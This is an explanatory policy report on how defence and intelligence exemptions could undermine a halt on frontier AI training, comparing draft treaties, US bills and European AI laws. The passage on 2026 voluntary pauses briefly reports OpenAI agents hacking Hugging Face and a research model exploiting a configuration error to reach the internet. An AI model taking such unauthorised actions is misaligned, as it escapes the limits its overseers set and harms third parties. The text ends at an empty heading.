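# Military and national-security exemptions from a halt on frontier AI training

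## What a training halt forbids and what a military exemption leaves open

A halt on frontier AI training would be a binding agreement or law that stops the training of AI systems above a stated level. Frontier training is meant to produce general-purpose systems at least as capable as the best existing ones. A military exemption is any rule, or gap in a rule, that lets defence or intelligence programmes continue work that the halt forbids to others. No binding halt existed in early December 2026, so any account of how an exemption would work is an inference from draft treaties, bills, current military programmes and older law.

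### Training, post-training and inference

A modern AI model is a large network of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, they train the existing model further, either on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions from it, without changing the weights.

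Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they take, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times as much computing as 10²⁵. In its *Summary* of a draft agreement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a halt, cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. FLOP is a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable over time as better algorithms and data make models more capable for the same number of operations.

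### How a halt would work

The full version of that draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is one of the most detailed designs. It proposes a coalition under the United States and China with three main controls.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ limit is low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and give that as a reason for caution.

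Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips whose supply depends on a few companies, which makes hardware easier to police than software. The draft would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be moved into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their rated speed, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

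The draft's remaining control restricts research on training methods that would sharply raise general capability or cut the computing it requires. The draft includes this limit because a fixed threshold becomes half as strict if a better algorithm halves the computing needed for a given capability.

An exemption can lift any of these controls separately, so its drafters have to specify which. If a defence ministry must respect the threshold but may keep inspectors away from its chips, nobody can check whether it complies. If it must open its chips to inspection but may research algorithms freely, it could experiment below the threshold for years and have much better methods ready when the halt ends. A ministry may also object more to inspectors than to the threshold itself. Under the draft, as MIRI describes it, American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve every run above 10²² FLOP,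 and a ministry might object to that even if it didn't want to train a large model.

### Where things stood in December 2026

In the US Congress, the bill closest to a halt was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During its pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

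The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to the count published on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. The bill will also lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

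A milder bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave training lawful by default but let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November its Democratic lead author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it. Lau and colleagues note that she might advance the new version without the Republican lead author, Jay Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

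The stops that did happen in 2026 were voluntary pauses, a company's own temporary halts to its own work:

- In August OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the decision to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.
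- In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.
- On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage of his essay that appears in StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Smaller-scale research carried on.

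OpenAI's August pause stopped post-training, while Anthropic's delay stopped pre-training. If drafters wrote "pre-training" in a law when they meant "training", the law would have covered Anthropic's run but not OpenAI's.

None of these pauses raised the question of a military exemption, because a company that pauses its own training does not bind any government and can resume whenever it likes. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks only a law can secure wide compliance. Unlike a voluntary pause, a law has to define whom it binds.

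### Four ways out of a halt

Military work can escape a halt through a scope exclusion, a purpose exception, silence or a waiver. The sample clauses here are invented for illustration.

A **scope exclusion** states that "This Agreement does not apply to activities for defence or national security." None of the agreement's controls would apply to those activities, so a defence ministry could train a general model of any size, build the cluster for it, pursue any research and report none of it. Contractors doing this work would also be exempt, because the clause covers the activity, whoever carries it out.

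A **purpose exception** might read, "A Party may conduct training that Article 4 forbids where its defence requires it." The defence ministry would still have to register its chips, admit inspectors and keep to the research limits, since those duties sit in other articles. If the state claims the right to decide for itself what its defence requires (lawyers call this a self-judging clause), the exception comes close to permitting whatever the ministry wants to train. The exception also doesn't limit what the resulting model can do, so a general-purpose model trained for military planning may be just as good at biology or AI research.

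A halt can exempt the military without mentioning it. If the rule is "No company shall train an AI model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP," a ministry could still train the model with its own staff on its own machines, because a ministry is not a company. This is the easiest exemption to miss, since the word "military" appears nowhere. But a treaty that says "No Party shall conduct or permit such training" binds the armed forces without mentioning them, because they are part of the state that signed. Domestic statutes need more care, because American courts ordinarily presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government itself, as the Supreme Court did in a 2019 case about the Postal Service.

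A **waiver** lets an official permit a run that the halt would otherwise forbid. The clause might read, "The Secretary may authorise a run above the threshold on finding that national security requires it." Until the official signs, the defence ministry is bound like everyone else. The waiver might then allow a single run below a fixed ceiling or give standing permission with no end date. An official may find it hard to refuse a defence minister in the same government. An international body would find it easier, and the MIRI draft gives one a comparable power for civilian ends. Its technical body could authorise specialised runs for purposes such as narrow medical uses. Unlike a scope exclusion, a waiver requires someone to make and sign a decision.

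### Cheating and the use of existing models

An exempt programme is a government or contractor project that trains models lawfully under an exemption. Secrecy does not reliably distinguish it from a violation, since an exempt programme may be highly classified and a state may break a halt openly. The legal difference is in how other states can respond. They can demand answers about a violation and impose sanctions, and the MIRI draft also allows targeted cyber or military action as a last resort. They have no grounds for complaint under the halt against an exempt programme, however capable its models become.

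Exemptions probably also make cheating harder to prove. A large undeclared cluster on an army base is strong evidence of a breach if no military may train above the threshold, but if some may, the owner can claim the cluster is for exempt training.

A halt on training may not restrict military use of existing models, because tasks such as summarising intercepted messages or planning supply routes involve inference rather than training. The MIRI draft aims to preserve the use of current AI. A related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt, excludes prompting from its definition of frontier methods because prompting does not change a model's parameters. A ministry may therefore not need an exemption to keep using the tools it already has. A training halt would also do little to limit the use of AI in targeting, so people who object to that use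 will need a different agreement.

The distinction between using a model and training one is not always clear. The Sanders–Casar pause would bar deployment of unreleased systems, including any model finished but not yet released when the law took effect. Existing models can also help to build their successors, by writing code or generating training data. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in November with an experimental rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* A halt would have to restrict such use through its research limits, because a training threshold does not count inference.

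### Three test cases

The table applies the four sample clauses to three projects, on the assumption that the halt would otherwise forbid each of them.

| | Air force fine-tunes a frozen model | Intelligence agency trains a new general model | Company trains one under a defence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Purpose exception | Lawful if defence requires it | Lawful only if "defence" includes intelligence | Lawful if defence requires it |
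| Silence (rule binds companies only) | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful for the company |
| Waiver | Lawful once signed | Lawful once signed | Lawful once signed, if it covers the contractor |

Proposals for a halt differ on whether an air force could fine-tune a frozen model, one whose weights have not changed since the halt began, on aircraft maintenance records. The treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It* classes any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Under the MIRI draft's limits, a modest job of this kind would probably stay below 10²² FLOP and need no permission. The Sanders–Casar pause would forbid the same job, however small, if the original model had taken 10²⁵ operations or more. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning toward the original run's compute, so a model that starts above the threshold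 stays above it. Negotiators who want to let armed forces maintain their existing models could therefore write a small post-training allowance for everyone and grant no military exemption. The allowance would need a cap, because the run that OpenAI held back in August was reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and the company called it a frontier run.

The intelligence agency's project is frontier training on any reading, so without an exemption it violates the halt, even if the head of government approved it. Many intelligence services sit outside the defence ministry, so a "defence" exemption written for armed forces may not cover them.

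Whether the company may train the model depends on wording that is easy to get wrong. The sample scope exclusion covers the contractor, but one that said "does not apply to the armed forces" would not. Under the rule that binds only companies, the ministry may train the model but the firm it hires may not. The company's engineers could get around this by working on government machines, with the ministry officially the trainer, so a halt has to define who conducts a run. It also has to settle who keeps the model. A firm that trained past the frontier during the halt would end it with experienced staff and perhaps the weights, while competitors that obeyed would have neither. This gives companies a commercial reason to seek such contracts.

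## How AI laws already exclude defence and intelligence

For a military exemption, negotiators of a halt would probably borrow wording that governments have already accepted, most likely from the European Union's AI Act or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Neither stops anyone from training a model, so an exemption that has little effect in either text could undo a halt.

### The EU AI Act

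The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mainly regulates AI products that people sell or use in the EU. The military exclusion is in paragraph 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2*, and it has three parts:

- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems in so far as suppliers provide them, or users use them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
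- It does not apply to systems kept off the EU market if people in the EU use only their output, and only for those same purposes.

The first part protects a state power, while the other two depend on purpose. A defence ministry gets no exclusion merely for being a defence ministry, and would have to comply if it used a military system for humanitarian relief. Contractors get the same treatment as ministries, because the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" that does the work. Recital 24, in the text from the Council of the European Union, confirms that this includes private entities. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They guide courts but create no rules themselves.)

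The same recital explains what happens to a system with both civil and military uses:

- If someone uses a military system for civilian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies to it and whoever uses it that way must make it comply.
- If a supplier markets one system for both purposes, the supplier must comply with the Act. Armed forces may still use the system for military work outside it.
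- If armed forces adopt a civilian system, modified or not, their military use falls outside the Act.

A company therefore can't free a commercial product from the Act by also selling it to an army.

The boundary of "national security" is less clear. Police work and public security stay under the Act, but a service that tracks a terrorist cell may be doing police work and national-security work at once. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, argues that the difficulty of telling the two apart could create further legal uncertainty. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the European Commission wants the exclusions read narrowly. The EU's Court of Justice can settle disputes, but a halt treaty might have no equivalent court. In 2020 the Court held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, and Verfassungsblog says a future ruling might bring the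 Act's exclusion into line with existing case law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not paragraph 3, which contains the exclusion.

Paragraph 3 mentions AI systems but not AI models. This is the most important detail for a halt, because developers train models, and a system is the product they build around one. The exclusions for scientific research (paragraph 6) and for development before release (paragraph 8) mention both. Under the Act, a ministry that trained a general model for its own use would probably not need the military exclusion. The duties on general-purpose models fall on providers that place them on the market, which means supplying them commercially, and paragraph 8 excludes most research and development before that point.

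A halt that copied Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts development before release, would forbid almost nothing, because training is part of that development. A halt that copied Article 2(3), with "training" in place of "AI systems", would not cover any run with a solely military purpose. Those runs could go ahead despite the ban, whereas the AI Act's exclusion only exempts military systems from a set of product rules.

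### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 treats defence and national security differently.

The exclusion for defence is broader. Under paragraph 4, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exclusion is defined by the subject of the work, and the paragraph sets no conditions.

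Paragraph 2 lets a party choose not to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The exemption depends on the activity and the interest it serves. These conditions offer some protection against abuses such as unlawful surveillance, but they would add little to a halt on frontier AI training, because no existing treaty limits how large a model a state may train.

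Neither paragraph mentions contractors. Both apply to types of work rather than types of organisation, so a contractor's work is probably outside the convention if the same work done by the ministry would be. Article 3 also begins by grouping public authorities with private actors that work on their behalf.

The article doesn't say what happens to a model made for both civil and military use. The convention's explanatory report, which guides interpretation, keeps dual-use systems in scope insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security. Even so, the convention's "related to" allows a broader exemption than the EU's "exclusively". Suppose a company trains a general model partly for an intelligence agency and partly for sale. A state could argue that the convention exempts the training because it is related to national security, but the training clearly wouldn't qualify for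 the EU's exemption. "Exclusively" is therefore the better wording for negotiators who want a narrow exemption.

### American measures

American frontier-AI laws mostly leave out government work through their definitions, without a clause labelled as an exemption.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no general exclusion for defence, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates large developers.

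In any case, neither state could stop the Pentagon from training a model, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly. States can apply general laws to federal contractors if those laws don't single the contractors out. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law because it applied special workers' compensation rules to federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site.

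A federal law could go further, but the main House draft does not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft of 2 June by Obernolte and Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors. Like California's law, it leaves lawful federal activity out of "catastrophic risk". It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $50 million in gross revenue the year before. The heavier duties, including audits, start at $500 million. An agency funded by Congress would probably not count as having revenue, so the draft would not reach a model that the agency trained itself.

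Sections 101 to 121, which contain the draft's frontier rules, don't separately exclude defence work or the contractors that do it. A large company that trained a frontier model for the Pentagon would still have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor, though it could leave the risks of lawful federal use out of its assessment. The draft leaves unclear whether a contractor's own training run counts as "activity of the Federal Government", and a company with a classified contract would have a strong incentive to argue that it does.

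The draft also deals only partly with secrecy. Developers may redact published documents to protect national security if they describe and justify each redaction, and they must keep the redacted material for five years. Auditors are entitled to unredacted records, though companies may restrict that access to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The audit section has no procedure for classified records.

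The draft would not stop a training run, because it is about transparency and audits. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" would matter more if Congress reused it in a halt that let an official stop any run posing such a risk. The official could not act on the risks of a lawful federal programme, even if the halt never mentioned defence. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating model development specifically, so state laws could not fill the gap.

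The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still because it is voluntary. President Trump and six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Defence programmes therefore need no exemption from it, and it can't compel a company to show its classified work to an auditor.

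### Separate talks on military AI

Governments that exclude military AI from general laws often say that it belongs in other forums, but those forums have produced no binding limits on military AI training.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) finds a clear separation between civil and military AI at the United Nations. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it limited both to non-military uses. The panel therefore has no mandate to study the risks of a defence ministry's frontier models.

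The military track is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges between states in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026, but did not open treaty negotiations.

States have held talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade but entered 2026 without an agreed definition of them. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word "lethal" in the description, while most states want to drop it, partly because it may leave a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage property. Negotiators of a halt can expect similar arguments over "frontier" and "general-purpose".

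Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, although it was not binding and would have constrained them little. If they won't accept voluntary principles on military AI, a binding limit on military training will probably be harder to get, though a state that refuses vague principles might still accept a specific limit that also binds its rival.

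These talks mostly concern how armed forces use AI, especially in weapons and targeting. When the UN secretary-general collected views on military AI for a 2025 report, many states asked for governance based on "the application and use of AI, rather than on the technology itself", as Bruun and colleagues summarise it. A halt would restrict the technology itself, since it limits training before anyone has chosen an application. If negotiators left military training to these forums, a large military training run could escape regulation, because the civil rules would exclude it and the military talks focus on use.

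The EU no longer separates civilian and military AI so strictly in its spending. Bruun and colleagues note that the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025 includes defence among its 11 flagship sectors, along with plans for highly secure computing capacity. They call this a departure from the EU's usual approach. European military AI may therefore receive support under a general AI strategy even though the general AI law doesn't cover it.

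### The case for exclusion and the dual-use objection

States justify excluding defence and intelligence from AI laws mainly on the ground that national security is their own responsibility. Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It also cites the special operational needs of security work and the national rules that apply to it. For military AI, it treats public international law as the more appropriate framework, particularly where lethal force is involved.

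Much of this reasoning does not apply to a halt. Article 4(2) determines whether the EU or its member states may regulate security work, but leaves open whether anyone should. The states that hold this power would be the parties to a halt treaty, and they can agree to limit it, as they do in arms-control treaties. The appeal to international law is also weak here, because the law of armed conflict governs how states fight and not how much computing power they use to train a model in peacetime. The argument from operational needs is stronger, because intelligence agencies have real secrets to protect, and a halt that ignored this would probably lose their governments' support.

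Critics reply that a dual-use model can escape regulation if it is labelled military. Civil-liberties groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, campaigned against a blanket national-security exclusion during negotiations on the AI Act. The Act's definitions give the objection some support. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so the provider has considerable influence over whether its product counts as military.

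The AI Act partly answers this objection, because a military system falls under the Act once someone uses it for civilian work. This works reasonably well for product rules. Suppose a company trains a general model under a defence contract, describes its purpose as military planning, and decides two years later to sell it to hospitals. The company would have to meet the product rules before the sale, and patients would have the same protection as with any other model.

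If a halt had the same clause, its rules would first apply at the sale, two years after the company had trained the model the halt was meant to prevent. Banning civilian sales would remove some of the commercial motive, but the model would still exist. A purpose test in a halt therefore has to apply before training starts, when the main evidence is the ministry's own description of what the model is for.

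## What proposed halts say about military training

Of the main proposals for a halt, a 2023 draft treaty addresses the military most directly, banning "civilian or military" development of AI systems above a set size. Later proposals mostly use general wording. Whether a defence ministry could keep training AI systems under them depends on whom each rule binds, whether it restricts people or machines, and who can approve exceptions. The two draft agreements by researchers would cover armed forces fairly well. The sponsors of the two bills in Congress were mainly concerned with technology companies, and it is unclear whether either bill would bind the Pentagon.

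### The 2023 compute-cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft two years later. Article II requires each member state to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above it. A second ban covers human-level AI and superintelligence "for civilian or military purposes", however little computing they take, so a ministry could not escape the treaty by training such a system more efficiently.

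"Civilian or military" is good drafting because it covers everyone. It includes a contractor whether its client is an army or a bank. It also includes an intelligence agency outside the defence ministry, which the word "defence" alone might miss.

The verb is weaker, because each state "undertakes to prohibit" development, which usually describes a duty to pass and enforce laws against other people. In Miotti's summary of the article, states agree "not to develop" such systems, and the phrase "military development" suggests that he meant to bind armed forces. Even so, a government could claim to have met its duty by passing a law that exempts its own agencies. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 closed this gap for nuclear tests by requiring its parties "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" the tests it covers. A halt could use the same verbs for training.

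The ban on possession and use goes well beyond a halt on training. It has no exception for existing systems, many of which were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Read literally, it would force an army to give up any such model it held and stop using any it rented. This would prevent existing models from helping to build their successors, but defence ministries would probably resist it more strongly than a ban on new training. Negotiators who want only a training halt should leave out "possession and use", at least for models that predate the agreement.

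Miotti is less careful about the military in other articles:

- For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, "any entity" must show that it follows safeguards such as outside audits. This paragraph lacks the phrase "civilian or military", which both of the bans include. A ministry's lawyers could argue that the omission was deliberate.
- Civilian developers would have to share evidence of dangerous AI development through a special channel. Military developers have no such duty, although their governments must report evidence of this kind to other states.
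- States must report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips, with no exception for military ones. The treaty doesn't define "large", so a ministry could decide that its own cluster is too small to report.
- The treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so on a literal reading most of a modern run would not count toward the limit. Anyone could use this loophole, but outsiders would find it hardest to challenge in a secret programme.

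The treaty would also be difficult to enforce against a military programme. It commits states to negotiate over outside investigators but does not yet give investigators any right of entry. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. The countries most able to run a large military programme could therefore block action against themselves.

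No official could waive the ban for a single run. But the parties would negotiate to create an international agency that could change the threshold, and lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would also research very powerful systems itself, although Miotti does not specify whether it could train one above the threshold.

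A related 2023 proposal, which Miotti wrote with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, would allow only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. No defence ministry could run its own exempt programme, but a military might still benefit from the consortium's work. Member states would have to decide whether armed forces may use the resulting models, and whether researchers may later join defence programmes at home.

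### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues describe the MIRI draft's limits as applying to training runs and chips, whoever owns them. A ministry, an intelligence agency or a contractor would face the same limits as a technology company. The stated aim is to assure the United States and China "that neither they nor anyone else is advancing AI capabilities". An exempt programme in either country would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

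The limit on chips would affect armed forces even if they never trained a model. Two standard eight-chip servers reach the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. A military headquarters that ran existing models on three such servers would have to admit monitors or move the machines. Neither may be practical on a warship. A defence ministry that accepted the training ban might still ask for an exemption from the hardware rules.

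Negotiators could meet this request without permitting any training, for example by allowing more chips at named bases if those chips can only run existing models. The hardware would have to enforce this restriction. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. Until such controls work, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

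Enforcing the research limits could also expose military secrets. The coalition would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, and in a weapons laboratory the people worth interviewing also know those secrets. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

The proposals also give intelligence agencies a large part in enforcement. They would help locate existing chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption and their own sources. An agency with an exempt programme would be looking for secret clusters abroad while running one of its own at home. Other governments might then doubt its findings, which is a practical reason to keep any exempt programme away from the agency that helps police the halt.

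The draft's exception for specialised civilian models is the most likely way for a large military training run to be lawful. A model that only classifies sonar signals is about as specialised as one that reads X-rays, so a navy could reasonably ask for the same treatment. A general model for military planning could not qualify on that basis. If negotiators want the exception to cover military work, they should define "application-specific" by what the finished model can do, because a ministry can describe almost any general model as a planning tool.

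The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, could create a broader exemption. Its first members would be the United States and China, and the thresholds could change after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues deliberately require only a small number of governments to approve a change, so that the coalition can respond quickly to new developments. This would also make it easier for the United States and China to agree on a higher limit for their own armed forces, perhaps over other members' objections. One remedy is to let the council tighten a limit quickly but require a wider vote to loosen it.

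### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Besides its temporary pause, the Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, applies the ban to any "person or entity". Neither the summary nor the longer announcement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* mentions the armed forces, federal agencies or defence contractors. Whether the ban covers military work therefore depends on how the bill defines "person" and "entity", and on whether it has a separate clause about the federal government.

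Contractors are probably covered. A company is a "person or entity" on any ordinary reading, so one that trained a forbidden system for the Pentagon would break the law unless another clause protected it. The company might argue that it is not liable for work the government validly ordered, a defence the Supreme Court accepted in a civil case in 1940. Courts would be less likely to accept that defence if the bill explicitly ruled out a government contract as an excuse.

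Whether the bill would cover federal agencies is much less certain. Courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government, but "entity" is a broader word and could include a department. The penalties suggest that the sponsors had private developers in mind. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and could also lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit their intellectual property. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The prison terms would apply to some company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Because a court can't dissolve the air force, it might conclude that Congress never meant the bill to regulate it.

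The bill's purpose supports a broader reading that covers government agencies. Sanders and Casar want to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world", and their definition includes a system capable of overthrowing the US government. An agency that built superintelligence would defeat that purpose as much as a company would. But courts start from the words of a statute, so the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "including any department or agency of the United States, and any contractor acting for it".

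Even if agencies are exempt, the bill could limit what they buy. According to Tom's Guide, it would prohibit acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing it, so a company that sold such a system to an exempt agency would still be distributing it. An agency that couldn't buy a system would have to train one with its own staff, which would probably be slower because most of the relevant expertise is in private companies.

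The bill would also restrict some capabilities short of superintelligence, several of which have military uses. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the banned "precursor characteristics" include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Helping to design nuclear weapons is lawful work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the American weapons laboratories. Contractors run both for the Department of Energy, so the bill could bind the laboratories even if it did not bind the department itself. The laboratories would have good reason to ask for a purpose exception.

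Cyber operations may already be partly exempt. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". "Unauthorized" might not cover attacks that the government orders. But both kinds of attack require the same skills, so a model that keeps them for military use could also carry out unauthorized attacks.

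Neither the summary nor the announcement includes a national-security waiver. The new department would still have wide discretion once the pause ended, because it would review advanced systems and write the rules for them. Roll Call reports that those rules would require developers to submit plans before development and obtain approval before "public deployment". The Los Angeles Times describes the approval requirement without the word "public". If the final law required approval only for public deployment, a contractor could deploy a classified military model without it.

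The new department would have cabinet rank, the same as the Department of Defense. If the two disagreed about a military system, the president would probably have to decide, and might want to maintain the halt but also have the system.

### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders introduced a second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in March. It would slow AI development by forbidding anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers and the effects of data centres on communities. It does not mention the military. It also doesn't restrict training, so an agency or contractor could train a model of any size on existing machines.

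The moratorium would limit growth in computing capacity, but an agency that already had a 20-megawatt site would not need an exemption to train a large model. The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", or if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has either very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts is enough for roughly 14,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. At half their rated speed, those chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three weeks.

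It is less clear whether the government could build a new site. The ban applies to construction itself, which "may not commence or proceed", so it doesn't depend on the builder being a company. Some government machines also meet the physical test. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore uses for nuclear-weapons work, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so it would meet the test even if nobody used it for AI. But the definition covers sites that an "entity" owns or operates, and the bill doesn't define "entity" either.

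Other provisions make most sense for private sites. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its energy use, water use and sources of finance. The bill has no exception for classified sites, and publishing a secret site's energy use would let foreign governments roughly estimate its computing power. Data centres built after the moratorium could receive no government subsidy for construction or operation, an odd condition for a site the government owns and pays for. The opening findings are mostly warnings from technology executives and AI researchers, and do not mention military programmes. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the moratorium covers the government's own data centres, but it plainly covers a contractor's.

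Two public calls for a halt are unclear about the military. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from March 2023, asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted the pause to "include all key actors". A ministry that trains its own models may or may not count as an AI lab. A later statement, which tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, seeks "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" without specifying whom it should bind. That wording would naturally include armed forces, but a government could still exempt them when turning it into law.

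The Secretary of Energy would also enforce the moratorium, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. If government sites were covered, the secretary would be inspecting the Energy Department's own weapons laboratories, so an inspector from another department would be more credible.

The bill's export rules are stricter than its construction ban. The commerce secretary would have to block shipments of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The bill makes no exception for allied armed forces or for American bases abroad. Read literally, it could stop the Pentagon from sending AI servers to a base in Germany while leaving it free to train on existing machines in Virginia. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and the defence department would likely ask for an exception.

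No official could grant a military exemption, because the moratorium bill has no waiver. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed the required laws and one of them expressly terminated it. But Congress could create a military exemption at any time, for example through a short clause in the annual defence bill. Few members might notice such a clause, so anyone monitoring the moratorium would also need to read defence legislation.

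### After the November elections

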